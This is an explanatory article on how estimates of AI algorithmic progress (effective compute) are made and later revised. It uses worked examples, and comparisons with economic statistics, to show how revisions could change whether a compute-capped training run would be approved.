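# Revising effective-compute estimates after AI training runs have been approved

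## What is an effective-compute estimate, and how could it decide whether a training run is approved?

An effective-compute estimate is an estimate of how much computation an AI training run would have taken if its developer had used the methods of some earlier year. Researchers use these estimates to compare models from different years. A government could also write them into law to limit how capable new models become. Developers would apply for permission before a large run, and an authority would grant it only if the run's effective compute stayed under a cap. But the estimates change as better data come in, so a run that was under the cap when it was approved may be well above it a year later.

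### From FLOP to effective compute

An AI model starts as little more than a very large set of arbitrary numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP in a training run is its training compute, which measures the run's raw size. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a thousand of these chips about a year at that speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach it.

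For a given set of methods, more compute fairly predictably yields a better model. But researchers keep finding better model designs and training procedures, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of this algorithmic progress: the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, and the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. A cap stated in FLOP requires the first measure, because it converts directly into a number of operations.

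The conversion uses an efficiency factor, A. Methods from a chosen reference year need A times as much computation as current methods to reach the same capability, so A is 1 in the reference year.

effective compute = A × raw FLOP

raw cap = K / A

Here K is the cap in reference-year FLOP. It stays fixed unless the law changes, but the raw cap, which developers have to plan around, shrinks as A grows. If the law capped raw FLOP without this correction, capability could rise every year without anyone breaking the rule.

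Raw FLOP is also ambiguous. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of general data. The EU's AI Act also counts later work such as fine-tuning, and the production of synthetic training data. The choice matters because, by estimates Heim and Koessler cite, enhancements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. A legislator can settle this ambiguity with a definition, after which a developer can count its own operations. A definition can't settle the value of A in the same way, because A is an estimate of something that happened across a whole field, much of it inside companies that do not publish their methods.

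### Vintages and revisions

Official statisticians have long published estimates of this kind and revised them later. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the number of payroll jobs each month from a survey of employers, then revises the figure in each of the next two months as late replies arrive. Once a year it also makes a benchmark revision, which corrects the series against a nearly complete count drawn from employers' unemployment-insurance records. The benchmark revision in February 2025 lowered the estimate for March 2024, first published in April 2024, by roughly 600,000 jobs, or about 0.4%.

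Each published version of an estimate is called a vintage. "Employment in March 2024" therefore has several values, and anyone who writes the phrase into a contract or statute has to say which vintage counts. The efficiency factor's value also depends on the vintage, and its corrections are likely to be far larger than 0.4%.

### A running example

Suppose a law sets K at 10²⁶ FLOP. Two years after the reference year, the authority in charge judges that methods have improved threefold a year. It publishes A = 9, which makes the raw cap about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer applies to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The run's effective compute is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine-tenths of K, so the authority approves it.

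A year later, the authority concludes from better evidence that progress over those two years was sixfold a year, and it revises A for the date of the approval from 9 to 36. The approved run now comes to 3.6 × 10²⁶ reference-year FLOP, or 3.6 times the cap, even though the developer has done only what its permit allowed. With the revised estimate, the authority would have refused any run above 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

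The original estimate can also be too high. Suppose a second developer applied on the same day for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At A = 9, the run's effective compute was 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the authority refused it. If later evidence suggests that progress was twofold a year, A for that date falls to 4 and the run's effective compute falls to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would then have been permissible all along, and the developer would have needlessly lost a year or more.

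| Estimate of A for the date of the decision | Implied progress per year | Raw cap (FLOP) | Effective compute of the 10²⁵ run | Effective compute of the 2 × 10²⁵ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (revised down) | 2× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵, under the cap | 8 × 10²⁵, under the cap |
| 9 (as first published) | 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵, under the cap | 1.8 × 10²⁶, over |
| 36 (revised up) | 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁶, over | 7.2 × 10²⁶, over |

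A revision changes the estimate of A for an earlier date, and it is easy to confuse with ordinary growth in A over time. If progress continues at threefold a year, A reaches 27 in the third year and the raw cap for new applicants drops to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap was designed to fall this way, and its fall casts no doubt on the earlier approval, which was based on the methods of its time.

Errors in the yearly rate also compound. If methods improve by a factor g each year, then after t years A = gᵗ. Replacing g with a corrected rate h multiplies the effective compute of every run at that date by (h/g)ᵗ. A rate that is half the correct one produces a fourfold error after two years, as in the example, and a 32-fold error after five. Even a small correction can matter. The approved run was at nine-tenths of the cap, so any value of A above 10 puts it over, and raising the yearly rate from 3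 to 3.2 is enough to do that. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so a correction from threefold to sixfold is well within the present disagreement.

### What laws and draft treaties use now

The laws that mention training compute measure it in raw FLOP and use it to select models for scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents, but may still train it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations, and above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, with a threshold of 10²⁶, but the governor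 vetoed it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that reviews all three, argues that a threshold should serve as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and that it needs a mechanism for updating.

Both the European and the American text provided for updates. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly. Heim and Koessler contrast this approach, a fixed number that an official may change, with a dynamic threshold that moves by rule, such as one that always sits a factor of ten below the largest run to date. A raw cap of K / A would also be dynamic, but it would depend on an estimate of algorithmic progress. A new estimate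 would change the cap automatically unless the law said otherwise, whereas under the European approach it has no legal effect until the Commission acts on it.

Heim and Koessler also doubt that a threshold should simply fall as algorithms become more efficient. Lowering it at the pace of algorithmic progress keeps it at a constant level of capability, but it also brings in startups and academic groups that can now reach that level, which raises costs for them and for the regulator. The same capability may also become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself, or more dangerous if attackers multiply. A fixed K reflects none of this, so under a cap on effective compute, someone would still need to reconsider K from time to time, separately from any revisions to A.

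The case for some adjustment has still grown stronger. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points to a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training stages. A reply on the same page narrows this to most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Even on the narrower reading, a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ raw FLOP, which was more than any known model had used in 2023, would miss some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

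Several draft international agreements go further than the laws and would prohibit training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveyed eight proposals in July 2026. Four deal mainly with verification and leave the threshold open. Of the other four, one would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. Three of these four also set a lower threshold, above which a run needs a licence or monitoring, at 10²² FLOP in one case and 10²⁵ in the other two. Some also limit computing speed or the compute that developers spend after pre-training. All of the training limits count raw operations.

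The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, proposes the strictest thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that models trained at any given scale keep getting more capable, and their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the parties modify the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Barnett, of the same institute, concludes that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train a dangerous model below it. Koopmanschap and Barten agree, but their analysis suggests a limit to how far it can be lowered. Inspectors can mostly find a facility of 10,000 high-end AI chips, chiefly by satellite, if its owners make no effort to conceal it, but detection gets much harder below that size. If the cap on raw compute falls as A rises,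 it will eventually forbid runs that fit inside buildings inspectors can't identify, even if A is accurate.

### Why regulators have not adopted effective compute

None of the laws or drafts sets its limit in effective compute, although many of these authors want thresholds to follow algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler considered the idea and recommended against regulatory use for now, largely because of measurement problems. Effective compute can only be calculated relative to a measure of performance, and researchers disagree about which measure to use and when in a model's life to take it. Loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text, is easy to measure and improves smoothly with compute, but it may be a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are a better guide, but their scores are noisier and can jump suddenly, and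 a developer can have its model underperform on purpose. Two honest analysts could therefore report different values of A for the same year if one used loss and the other used benchmarks.

Heim and Koessler also object that a developer knows roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts, but can't reliably forecast its effective compute, which depends on how well the finished model performs. An outside body might need proprietary details of the training method to check the figure, and publication could reveal a company's algorithmic advances to its rivals. They therefore see effective compute as a tool for use inside companies, which already use it to decide when to pause and test a model under their own safety policies. They suggest that with standard methods it might one day have a wider use, as the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

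Using a published value of A, as in the running example, avoids part of this problem because the authority does not have to measure the run itself. It multiplies the planned FLOP by a figure for the field as a whole, which it can do before training begins. However, that figure may fit the applicant badly. A developer two years ahead of its competitors gets more out of each operation than A implies, and one with dated methods gets less, yet both face the same raw cap. The authority must also still choose between loss and benchmarks, and its choice applies to every developer.

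As of early December 2026, a binding cap on effective compute has been proposed but no government has enacted one, and the closest recent ideas use other quantities. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, a restatement of loss, as a metric that developers could share. He proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, but he did not say what the first limit should be. Such a limit would not require A, because it would depend on how well a model predicts text and not on how many operations were used to train it. However, perplexity is hard to compare between developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces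 per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss curve. He welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. He also noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

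*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into capabilities research, at 15% in its main scenario. In the US Congress, the argument in the autumn was over the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, and a weaker draft that Anthropic had circulated. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the dispute was about who may evaluate models and how easily the government may block one. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of great harm, whatever the model's compute. An international cap looks even further off. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, America must stay ahead of China. According to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026), the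 executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

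## Why do the estimates change, and by how much?

Nobody can observe the efficiency factor directly, so analysts infer it from finished models by comparing how much computation each one took with how well it performs. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and researchers disagree about how to measure performance. The two best-known estimates of the yearly gain are about threefold and about sixfold, and each falls within the other's uncertainty interval.

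### Estimating the rate from published losses

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023, and much later work starts from their figure. They collected more than 400 language models tested on one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. For 231 of these, they had the data the calculation required: the model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. They then kept at most three models per paper so that a single research group's results would not count many times over.

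The calculation begins with a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss L from the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + P / Nᵅ + Q / Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from having finite data. P, Q, α and β are constants fitted to the observed losses. The equation doesn't account for better methods, so Ho and colleagues extended it by assuming that progress acts as if it enlarged every model and every dataset by a steady percentage each year. After t years, a model with N parameters and a dataset of size D performs like an older one with N × eᵘᵗ parameters and a dataset of size D × eᵛᵗ.

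Fitting the extended equation to the data gives the growth rates u and v. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (u + v) years. The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

After three years (36 months), A is 2 raised to the power 36/8.4, or about 20. The ends of the interval give about 6 and 256. If K is 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the running example, the raw cap in the third year would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the central estimate, and from 4 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP across the interval.

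The data behind this estimate stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training. According to the paper, the method also cannot give reliable figures for short periods, which is a problem for an authority that wants a new value of A every year. Developers tended to adopt better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so the data do not cleanly separate their effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis which found that correcting for this overlap could cut the estimated gain from algorithms by a factor of ten.

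### Estimating the rate from benchmark scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used test results instead of loss. A single benchmark is of little use over a long period, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the maximum. The paper therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. The scale gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

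They then related capability S to training compute F:

S = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within families that share a training recipe, where differences in capability should come from compute alone. Three families had enough data, each a generation of Meta's LLaMA models, and their average k was 0.168. That value was then used to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's improvement with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

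That gives A = 36 after two years, the revised value in the running example. But the rate depends heavily on k. The first two LLaMA families imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20×. The paper includes the LLaMA 3.1 result, despite doubts about it, because there was no strong reason to leave it out. Across the three families, the estimates run from 1× to 50× a year. Following the models with the most efficient methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

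Effective-compute estimates can change because analysts correct their data, change how they make the estimate, change what they are measuring, or learn only later what a known method can do. A confidence interval accounts for only some of these changes.

### Corrected source data

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so analysts have to correct source data. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

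When a model turns out to have used less compute than analysts believed, its capability has not changed, so its methods must have been better than they thought. Suppose methods from the reference year would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match a new model. Analysts believe the developer used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so they calculate A = 9. The developer then reveals it used 10²⁶ FLOP, and A becomes 27. The threefold overstatement is an assumption, since the disclosure sets an upper bound for most models and does not show how far off the public estimates were.

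In the running example, this correction would cut the raw cap from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The approved run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then be 2.7 times K, although its developer might have no connection to the company that made the disclosure. If analysts had also overstated the compute of the reference-year models threefold, the two errors would cancel and A would stay at 9. A rises only if the overstatement grew between the two dates. Here it grew from nothing to threefold in two years, which raises the implied yearly gain from 3× to about 5.2×.

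Public estimates of compute rest on several guesses, so it can be hard to tell which one was wrong. Vladimir_Nesov, who replied to backslashN's comment on the disclosure, had put the training of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He now suspects that he misjudged the number format the chips used for arithmetic, how fully Anthropic's hardware was used, and how much text the models were trained on per parameter. He now guesses that training took about half as much hardware time as he had thought. As of early December, Epoch AI, the research group behind much of the public data on training compute, does not appear to have revised its figures for Claude. The disclosure concerns models from 2026, and the *Rosetta Stone* data are older, so it would mainly affect future estimates of A.

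Some of the data also arrive late. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the last of these is well ahead of the company's best public model. An estimate of A for November 2026 that used only released models would have left out the November model.

An authority may fill such gaps by extending the past trend, but the trend can break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a break around February 2026 in OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. Since then loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also lower loss, so A did not necessarily grow seven times faster, but the break is a good reason to doubt a 2026 figure extrapolated from earlier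 years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration in its benchmark-based capability index to April 2024, roughly when developers began to train models to reason at length before they answer.

A confidence interval reflects only some errors in the data. If analysts guess too high for some models and too low for others, the points scatter more widely around the trend and the interval widens. If they guess too high for all of one company's recent models, the points may still lie close to a line, so the interval can stay narrow despite the errors. Analysts also tend to depend on the companies to correct such errors. McCandlish said that laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and that disclosure had a downside for Anthropic. Under a cap on effective compute, the downside would be greater, because a company that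 revealed how little compute it had used would also tighten its own cap.

### Changed methods

Ho and colleagues revised their estimate within a year. In the March version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, their preferred model gave a doubling time of 8.4 months. In the version published in the proceedings of the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, it is 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. The abstract still says "approximately every 8 months", and the description of the dataset is the same.

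This difference of 2.3 months is enough to change the decision in the running example. At 8.4 months, A after two years is about 7, and the run of 10²⁵ FLOP comes to 7 × 10²⁵, well under K. At 6.1 months, A is about 15 and the run comes to 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is 50% more than the law allows.

The conference version also gives a doubling time of 7.5 months for all the candidate models combined, and the legend of one figure swaps this number with the 6.1. If the legend were right and the text wrong, A after two years would be 9.2 and the run would just pass. An authority that took its value of A from the paper would have to settle which is right, although nobody needed to for a research paper whose abstract gives a doubling time of about 8 months and an interval of 2 to 22 months.

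The estimate also depends on the choice of equation. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well the rest predicted it. The version they preferred did slightly worse than the best one, but it was simpler and gave a single rate of progress for all three text collections. In the March paper, pooling the ten best versions gave a median of 7.8 months and widened the interval to 1.5–17.6 months. Such a pooled interval covers some changes of method, but only switches to equations that the researchers thought to try.

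Another approach is to test each known improvement separately and multiply the gains. Gundlach and colleagues tried this with a very small language model. They replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Multiplying four of these gains implied that the modern design was 3.43 times as efficient as the old one. When they replaced all four components at once, they found it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The modern components work well together, so removing any one of them reduces efficiency by more than its share of the total gain. They also found that papers introducing an improvement tend to report larger gains from it than independent tests do. An authority that calculated A from such papers could expect to revise it downward.

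### Changed definitions

The largest differences between published figures come from measuring different things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article in which Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, lists nearly equal pre-training losses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, which score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Between the first model and the last, Anthropic's methods improved a good deal as measured by capability but barely as measured by loss, because pre-training loss leaves out whatever a model learns afterwards.

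The *Rosetta Stone* scale gives an idea of the size of this gap. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22. At the average slope of 0.168, a developer using unchanged methods would need about eleven times the compute to make that improvement. This figure overstates the gain in training efficiency, because 3.7 Sonnet got its score while reasoning at length before each answer, which takes extra compute when the model is used, and because its later training also took some compute. Even so, an authority that switched from loss to benchmarks could find its value of A several times higher without learning anything new about the models.

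The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, but it also scores lower on the index, at 137 against 149.

Estimates can also agree while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on several such studies, discusses three published results that look almost the same, with compute requirements halving every 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of them measure the compute needed to train a model, while the third measures the compute needed to run one. The essay attributes most of the gain in the third result to distillation, in which developers train small models to imitate larger ones. A cap on training should therefore not use that result.

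Barnett cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year, which spans several of these definitions. The bottom is close to the figure that Ho and colleagues derived from loss. The top comes from Scher's December 2025 LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Scher examines how quickly later models match a capability that earlier ones reached, and how much less compute they need. The post's lower estimates, for three bands of capability, are still yearly falls of 16- to 26-fold in the compute required.

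A commenter on the post thought that it overestimated the rate because developers may tune later models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and later models are more likely to have had training in reasoning. The first two objections would mean that part of the measured gain is not real. But reasoning training does make models more capable, so leaving it out of A would be hard to justify if the cap is meant to limit what models can do.

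Applied to the run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the running example, the estimates give very different results:

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | A after two years | Effective compute of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | Loss | 2.7× | 7 | 7 × 10²⁵, under the cap |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | Loss | 3.9× | 15 | 1.5 × 10²⁶, over |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Benchmarks | 6× | 36 | 3.6 × 10²⁶, over |
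| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient methods | Benchmarks | 9× | 81 | 8.1 × 10²⁶, over |
| Top of Barnett's range | Benchmarks | 60× | 3,600 | 3.6 × 10²⁸, over |

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about one particular quantity, so it doesn't cover a change of definition. A narrow interval around a rate based on loss, for example, gives an authority very little information about the rate based on benchmarks. A legislator could prevent most revisions of this kind by writing the measure into the law, but the law would then require that measure even if researchers later found a better one.

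### Late discoveries

An estimate can change even when the data, method and definition stay the same, because researchers learn that a technique they already knew helps more than they had thought. Some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller size, where experiments take less compute, would reasonably conclude that it hardly mattered.

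The evidence that real techniques behave this way comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues. They set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues' rate implies over roughly a decade. Ho and colleagues were cautious about that number because they did not directly observe a gain that large in their data. Gundlach and colleagues tested some techniques in small experiments and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other techniques, which they assessed from published work, added less than another factor of 10, so more than 99% of the gain was still unexplained.

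They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM, which processes text in order, was the standard design before 2017, and the transformer has since replaced it. The transformer improved faster as compute grew. When they extended the trend to runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP and added the other gains, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Of that, 91% came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and from Chinchilla, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

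A small difference in how fast two methods improve with compute can produce a large difference in the efficiency factor, A. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to F⁻ᵖ with the old method and F⁻ᑫ with the new one, where F is the number of training operations and q is larger than p. A developer using the old method then needs a number of operations proportional to F^(q/p) to match a run of F operations with the new method, so A grows as F^(q/p − 1). If q is 20% larger than p, A is about four times as high for a run a thousand times bigger.

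A single published value of A will be too high for runs smaller than the ones it was based on and too low for larger ones, so revisions could go either way. If an authority relied on small experiments, it would probably have to raise A for past years once someone used the same techniques in a large run. If it extrapolated from frontier runs, it would attribute to small developers a gain they never had.

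The reference year affects how much of this ends up in A. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another. A law with 2024 as its reference year would leave out the move from LSTMs to transformers, because developers had made it years before. New techniques whose benefits grow with scale could still affect its estimates. Davidson thinks the size of the problem depends on how people measure progress. He guesses that AI companies measure theirs every few months, in which case the problem would distort their figures only slightly. An authority could get some of the same benefit by comparing each year's methods with the previous year's, in runs of the size developers currently use.

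Discoveries after training have a similar effect. If someone finds a better way to prompt or fine-tune a model from two years ago, the model's scores go up, and analysts infer a higher value of A for the year it was trained.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for any of this. The interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months depends on the assumption that α and β stayed constant from 2012 to 2023, which rules out the kind of change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues also tested versions in which these exponents varied over time, and those predicted the data almost as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes that gains do not depend on scale, because there was too little data to test this in detail.

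### Revisions and new studies

The published rate was 2.7× a year in March 2024 and about 6× in December 2025. The two studies covered different models and periods and measured performance differently, so both figures could be right, and the second is not a revision of the first. The difference between them is therefore weak evidence of how much an official estimate would change once an authority had fixed its data, measure and method.

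The preprint and the conference version of Ho and colleagues' study are much closer to true vintages, since they estimate the same quantity for the same years. Epoch AI's capability index, which applies the *Rosetta Stone* approach to continuously updated data, is closer still to an official statistic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, on 4 November 2026 the group moved the index to a Bayesian model, which combines the data with explicit prior assumptions. Statistical agencies make similar changes of method within a continuing series. But the index measures capability, so an authority would still have to combine it with compute data to get A. Efficiency estimates therefore have very little revision history of their own, and a regulator will have few vintages to compare when checking whether early figures tend to be too low.

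## Can a regulator allow for a revision before it happens?

An authority that expects its estimate of A to change can correct for the change in advance only if something known at the time helps predict the direction of the revision. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, because governments and central banks have to act on early figures for output and employment that statistical agencies later revise. Much of the evidence comes from real-time data sets, which keep every version of a series so that researchers can see which figures were available on a given date. Croushore, who began building a large US data set of this kind in the mid-1990s, reviews this work in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (2008).

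### News and noise

In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) describe two ways a first figure can be wrong. The agency may have made the best possible forecast from incomplete data, in which case the revision reflects facts that nobody had yet, which they call news. Or it may have published a measurement with random error, in which case the revision removes noise.

Let x be the true value of log A and y the first published value. Logarithms are convenient here because errors in A multiply.

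News: x = y + e, where e is uncorrelated with y

Noise: y = x + u, where u is uncorrelated with x

If revisions are news, y says nothing about which way the revision will go, and the authority should use it as it stands. If they are noise, an unusually high y is probably high partly because u happened to be positive, so the later figure will tend to be lower. The authority should then pull y towards m, the value it would have expected before it saw the new data. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Clements and Galvão (2019), in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting*, give the best weight:

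estimate of x = m + γ(y − m)

γ = σₓ² / (σₓ² + σᵤ²)

Here σₓ² is the variance of the true value around m, and σᵤ² is the variance of the measurement error.

Suppose the authority expected A = 9 after two years from the past trend, but the new data give 36. If revisions are news, it should use 36, which puts the raw cap at 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they are noise and the measurement error has the same variance as the true value, γ is ½ and it should use 18, which doubles the cap to 5.6 × 10²⁴. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, γ is ¼, A is about 13 and the cap is 7.9 × 10²⁴. So misclassifying the revisions can easily loosen or tighten the cap by a factor of two or more.

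To find out which description fits, researchers collect many pairs of first and later figures and run two regressions:

later − first = α + β × first + error

later − first = α′ + β′ × later + error

If revisions are news, β should be zero, because the first figure does not predict the revision. If they are noise, β′ should be zero and β negative. In the simplest case, where m is constant, β equals γ − 1, so the regression used to detect noise also gives the correction for it. If the data reject both hypotheses, the revisions are a mixture or something else. If they reject neither, there are too few data to tell.

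An agency can make its later revisions news instead of noise by shrinking its estimate before publishing it. Croushore gives an invented example in which a survey puts output growth at 1.2%, while employment and productivity figures imply 2.5% and income figures imply 0.8%. If past data show that weighting the three equally gives the best forecast, the agency can publish their average, 1.5%, and later revisions will contain only news. A regulator who shrank the 1.5% again would overcorrect.

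### The record of economic statistics

Mankiw and Shapiro compared four early estimates of quarterly growth in US gross national product (GNP), then the main measure of the country's output, with the figures available in February 1985. They covered the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. Revisions from the estimate made 15 days after the quarter to the final one had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points of real annual growth. When the 15-day estimate showed no growth, there was still an 18% chance that the final one would be above 2%.

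But the early estimates did not predict these revisions, and neither did interest rates, share prices or the time of year. Later estimates also varied more than earlier ones, as expected if revisions reflect new information, because a good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts. The standard deviation of growth in current dollars rose from 4.0 points in the earliest estimate to 5.7 in the final one. The exception was a small, predictable revision between the 45-day and 75-day estimates. Mankiw and Shapiro warn that the short sample weakens some of their tests.

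The money stock gave the opposite result, with early figures that behaved like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that, whereas staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis meet to adjust the GNP estimates before releasing them, the Federal Reserve may be reluctant to use discretion in estimating the money stock because it also controls it. An authority that estimated A and also enforced the cap could be reluctant for the same reason, and its first figures would then be noisier than necessary.

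Studies of more series have been less favorable to the agencies. Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved*, finds that revisions to major US macroeconomic variables are large, do not average zero, and are predictable from information available when the first figure comes out. Clements and Galvão report a test of 25 US variables over nearly 150 quarters, from 1970 to 2007, that compared the first estimate of each quarter with the fifteenth. Revisions looked like news for nine variables and like noise for seven, and did not clearly fit either category for the other nine.

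It is also easier to find a pattern in past revisions than to use it to predict the next one. Croushore lists only four studies, including Aruoba's, that had predicted revisions using what was known at the time. He thinks this is partly because apparent bias can come from a change of definition at a benchmark revision, which nobody could have predicted. In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (2026), Croushore later tried a similar correction on professional forecasters' predictions of US inflation. Even where the past bias was clear, correcting for it often failed to improve the next forecast. In some cases it cut the typical error by 5% or more, but the improvement was never statistically significant.

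If revisions follow a real pattern, the agency can remove it by changing how it compiles the estimates. The Federal Reserve did this when revisions to US industrial production proved predictable, and they stopped being predictable.

The efficiency factor A is the product of all the yearly gains since the reference year, so it also matters whether errors in different years cancel. In the US national accounts, they often do not. For example, average growth in consumer spending from 1990 to 1994 was 2.1% a year in the August 1999 vintage and 2.6% in the August 2007 vintage.

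### The output gap

The output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its trend or potential level, resembles the efficiency factor more closely than GNP does. Agencies can count GNP more fully as time passes, but nobody ever observes potential output. Economists infer it by fitting a model to past data, much as analysts infer A from a fitted relationship between compute and performance, and no later count will reveal the true value of either. In both cases, the decision also depends on the most recent value, where a trend is hardest to estimate because the data that would show its direction do not exist yet.

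Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, reconstructed the output gap estimates that eight standard methods would have produced in each quarter from 1966 to 1997, using only the data available then. They compared these with estimates made from the data of early 2000. For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. For five, the first estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time, showing the economy below its potential when the later estimate put it above, or the reverse. The revisions were also persistent, so an estimate that was too low in one quarter was very likely to be too low in the next.

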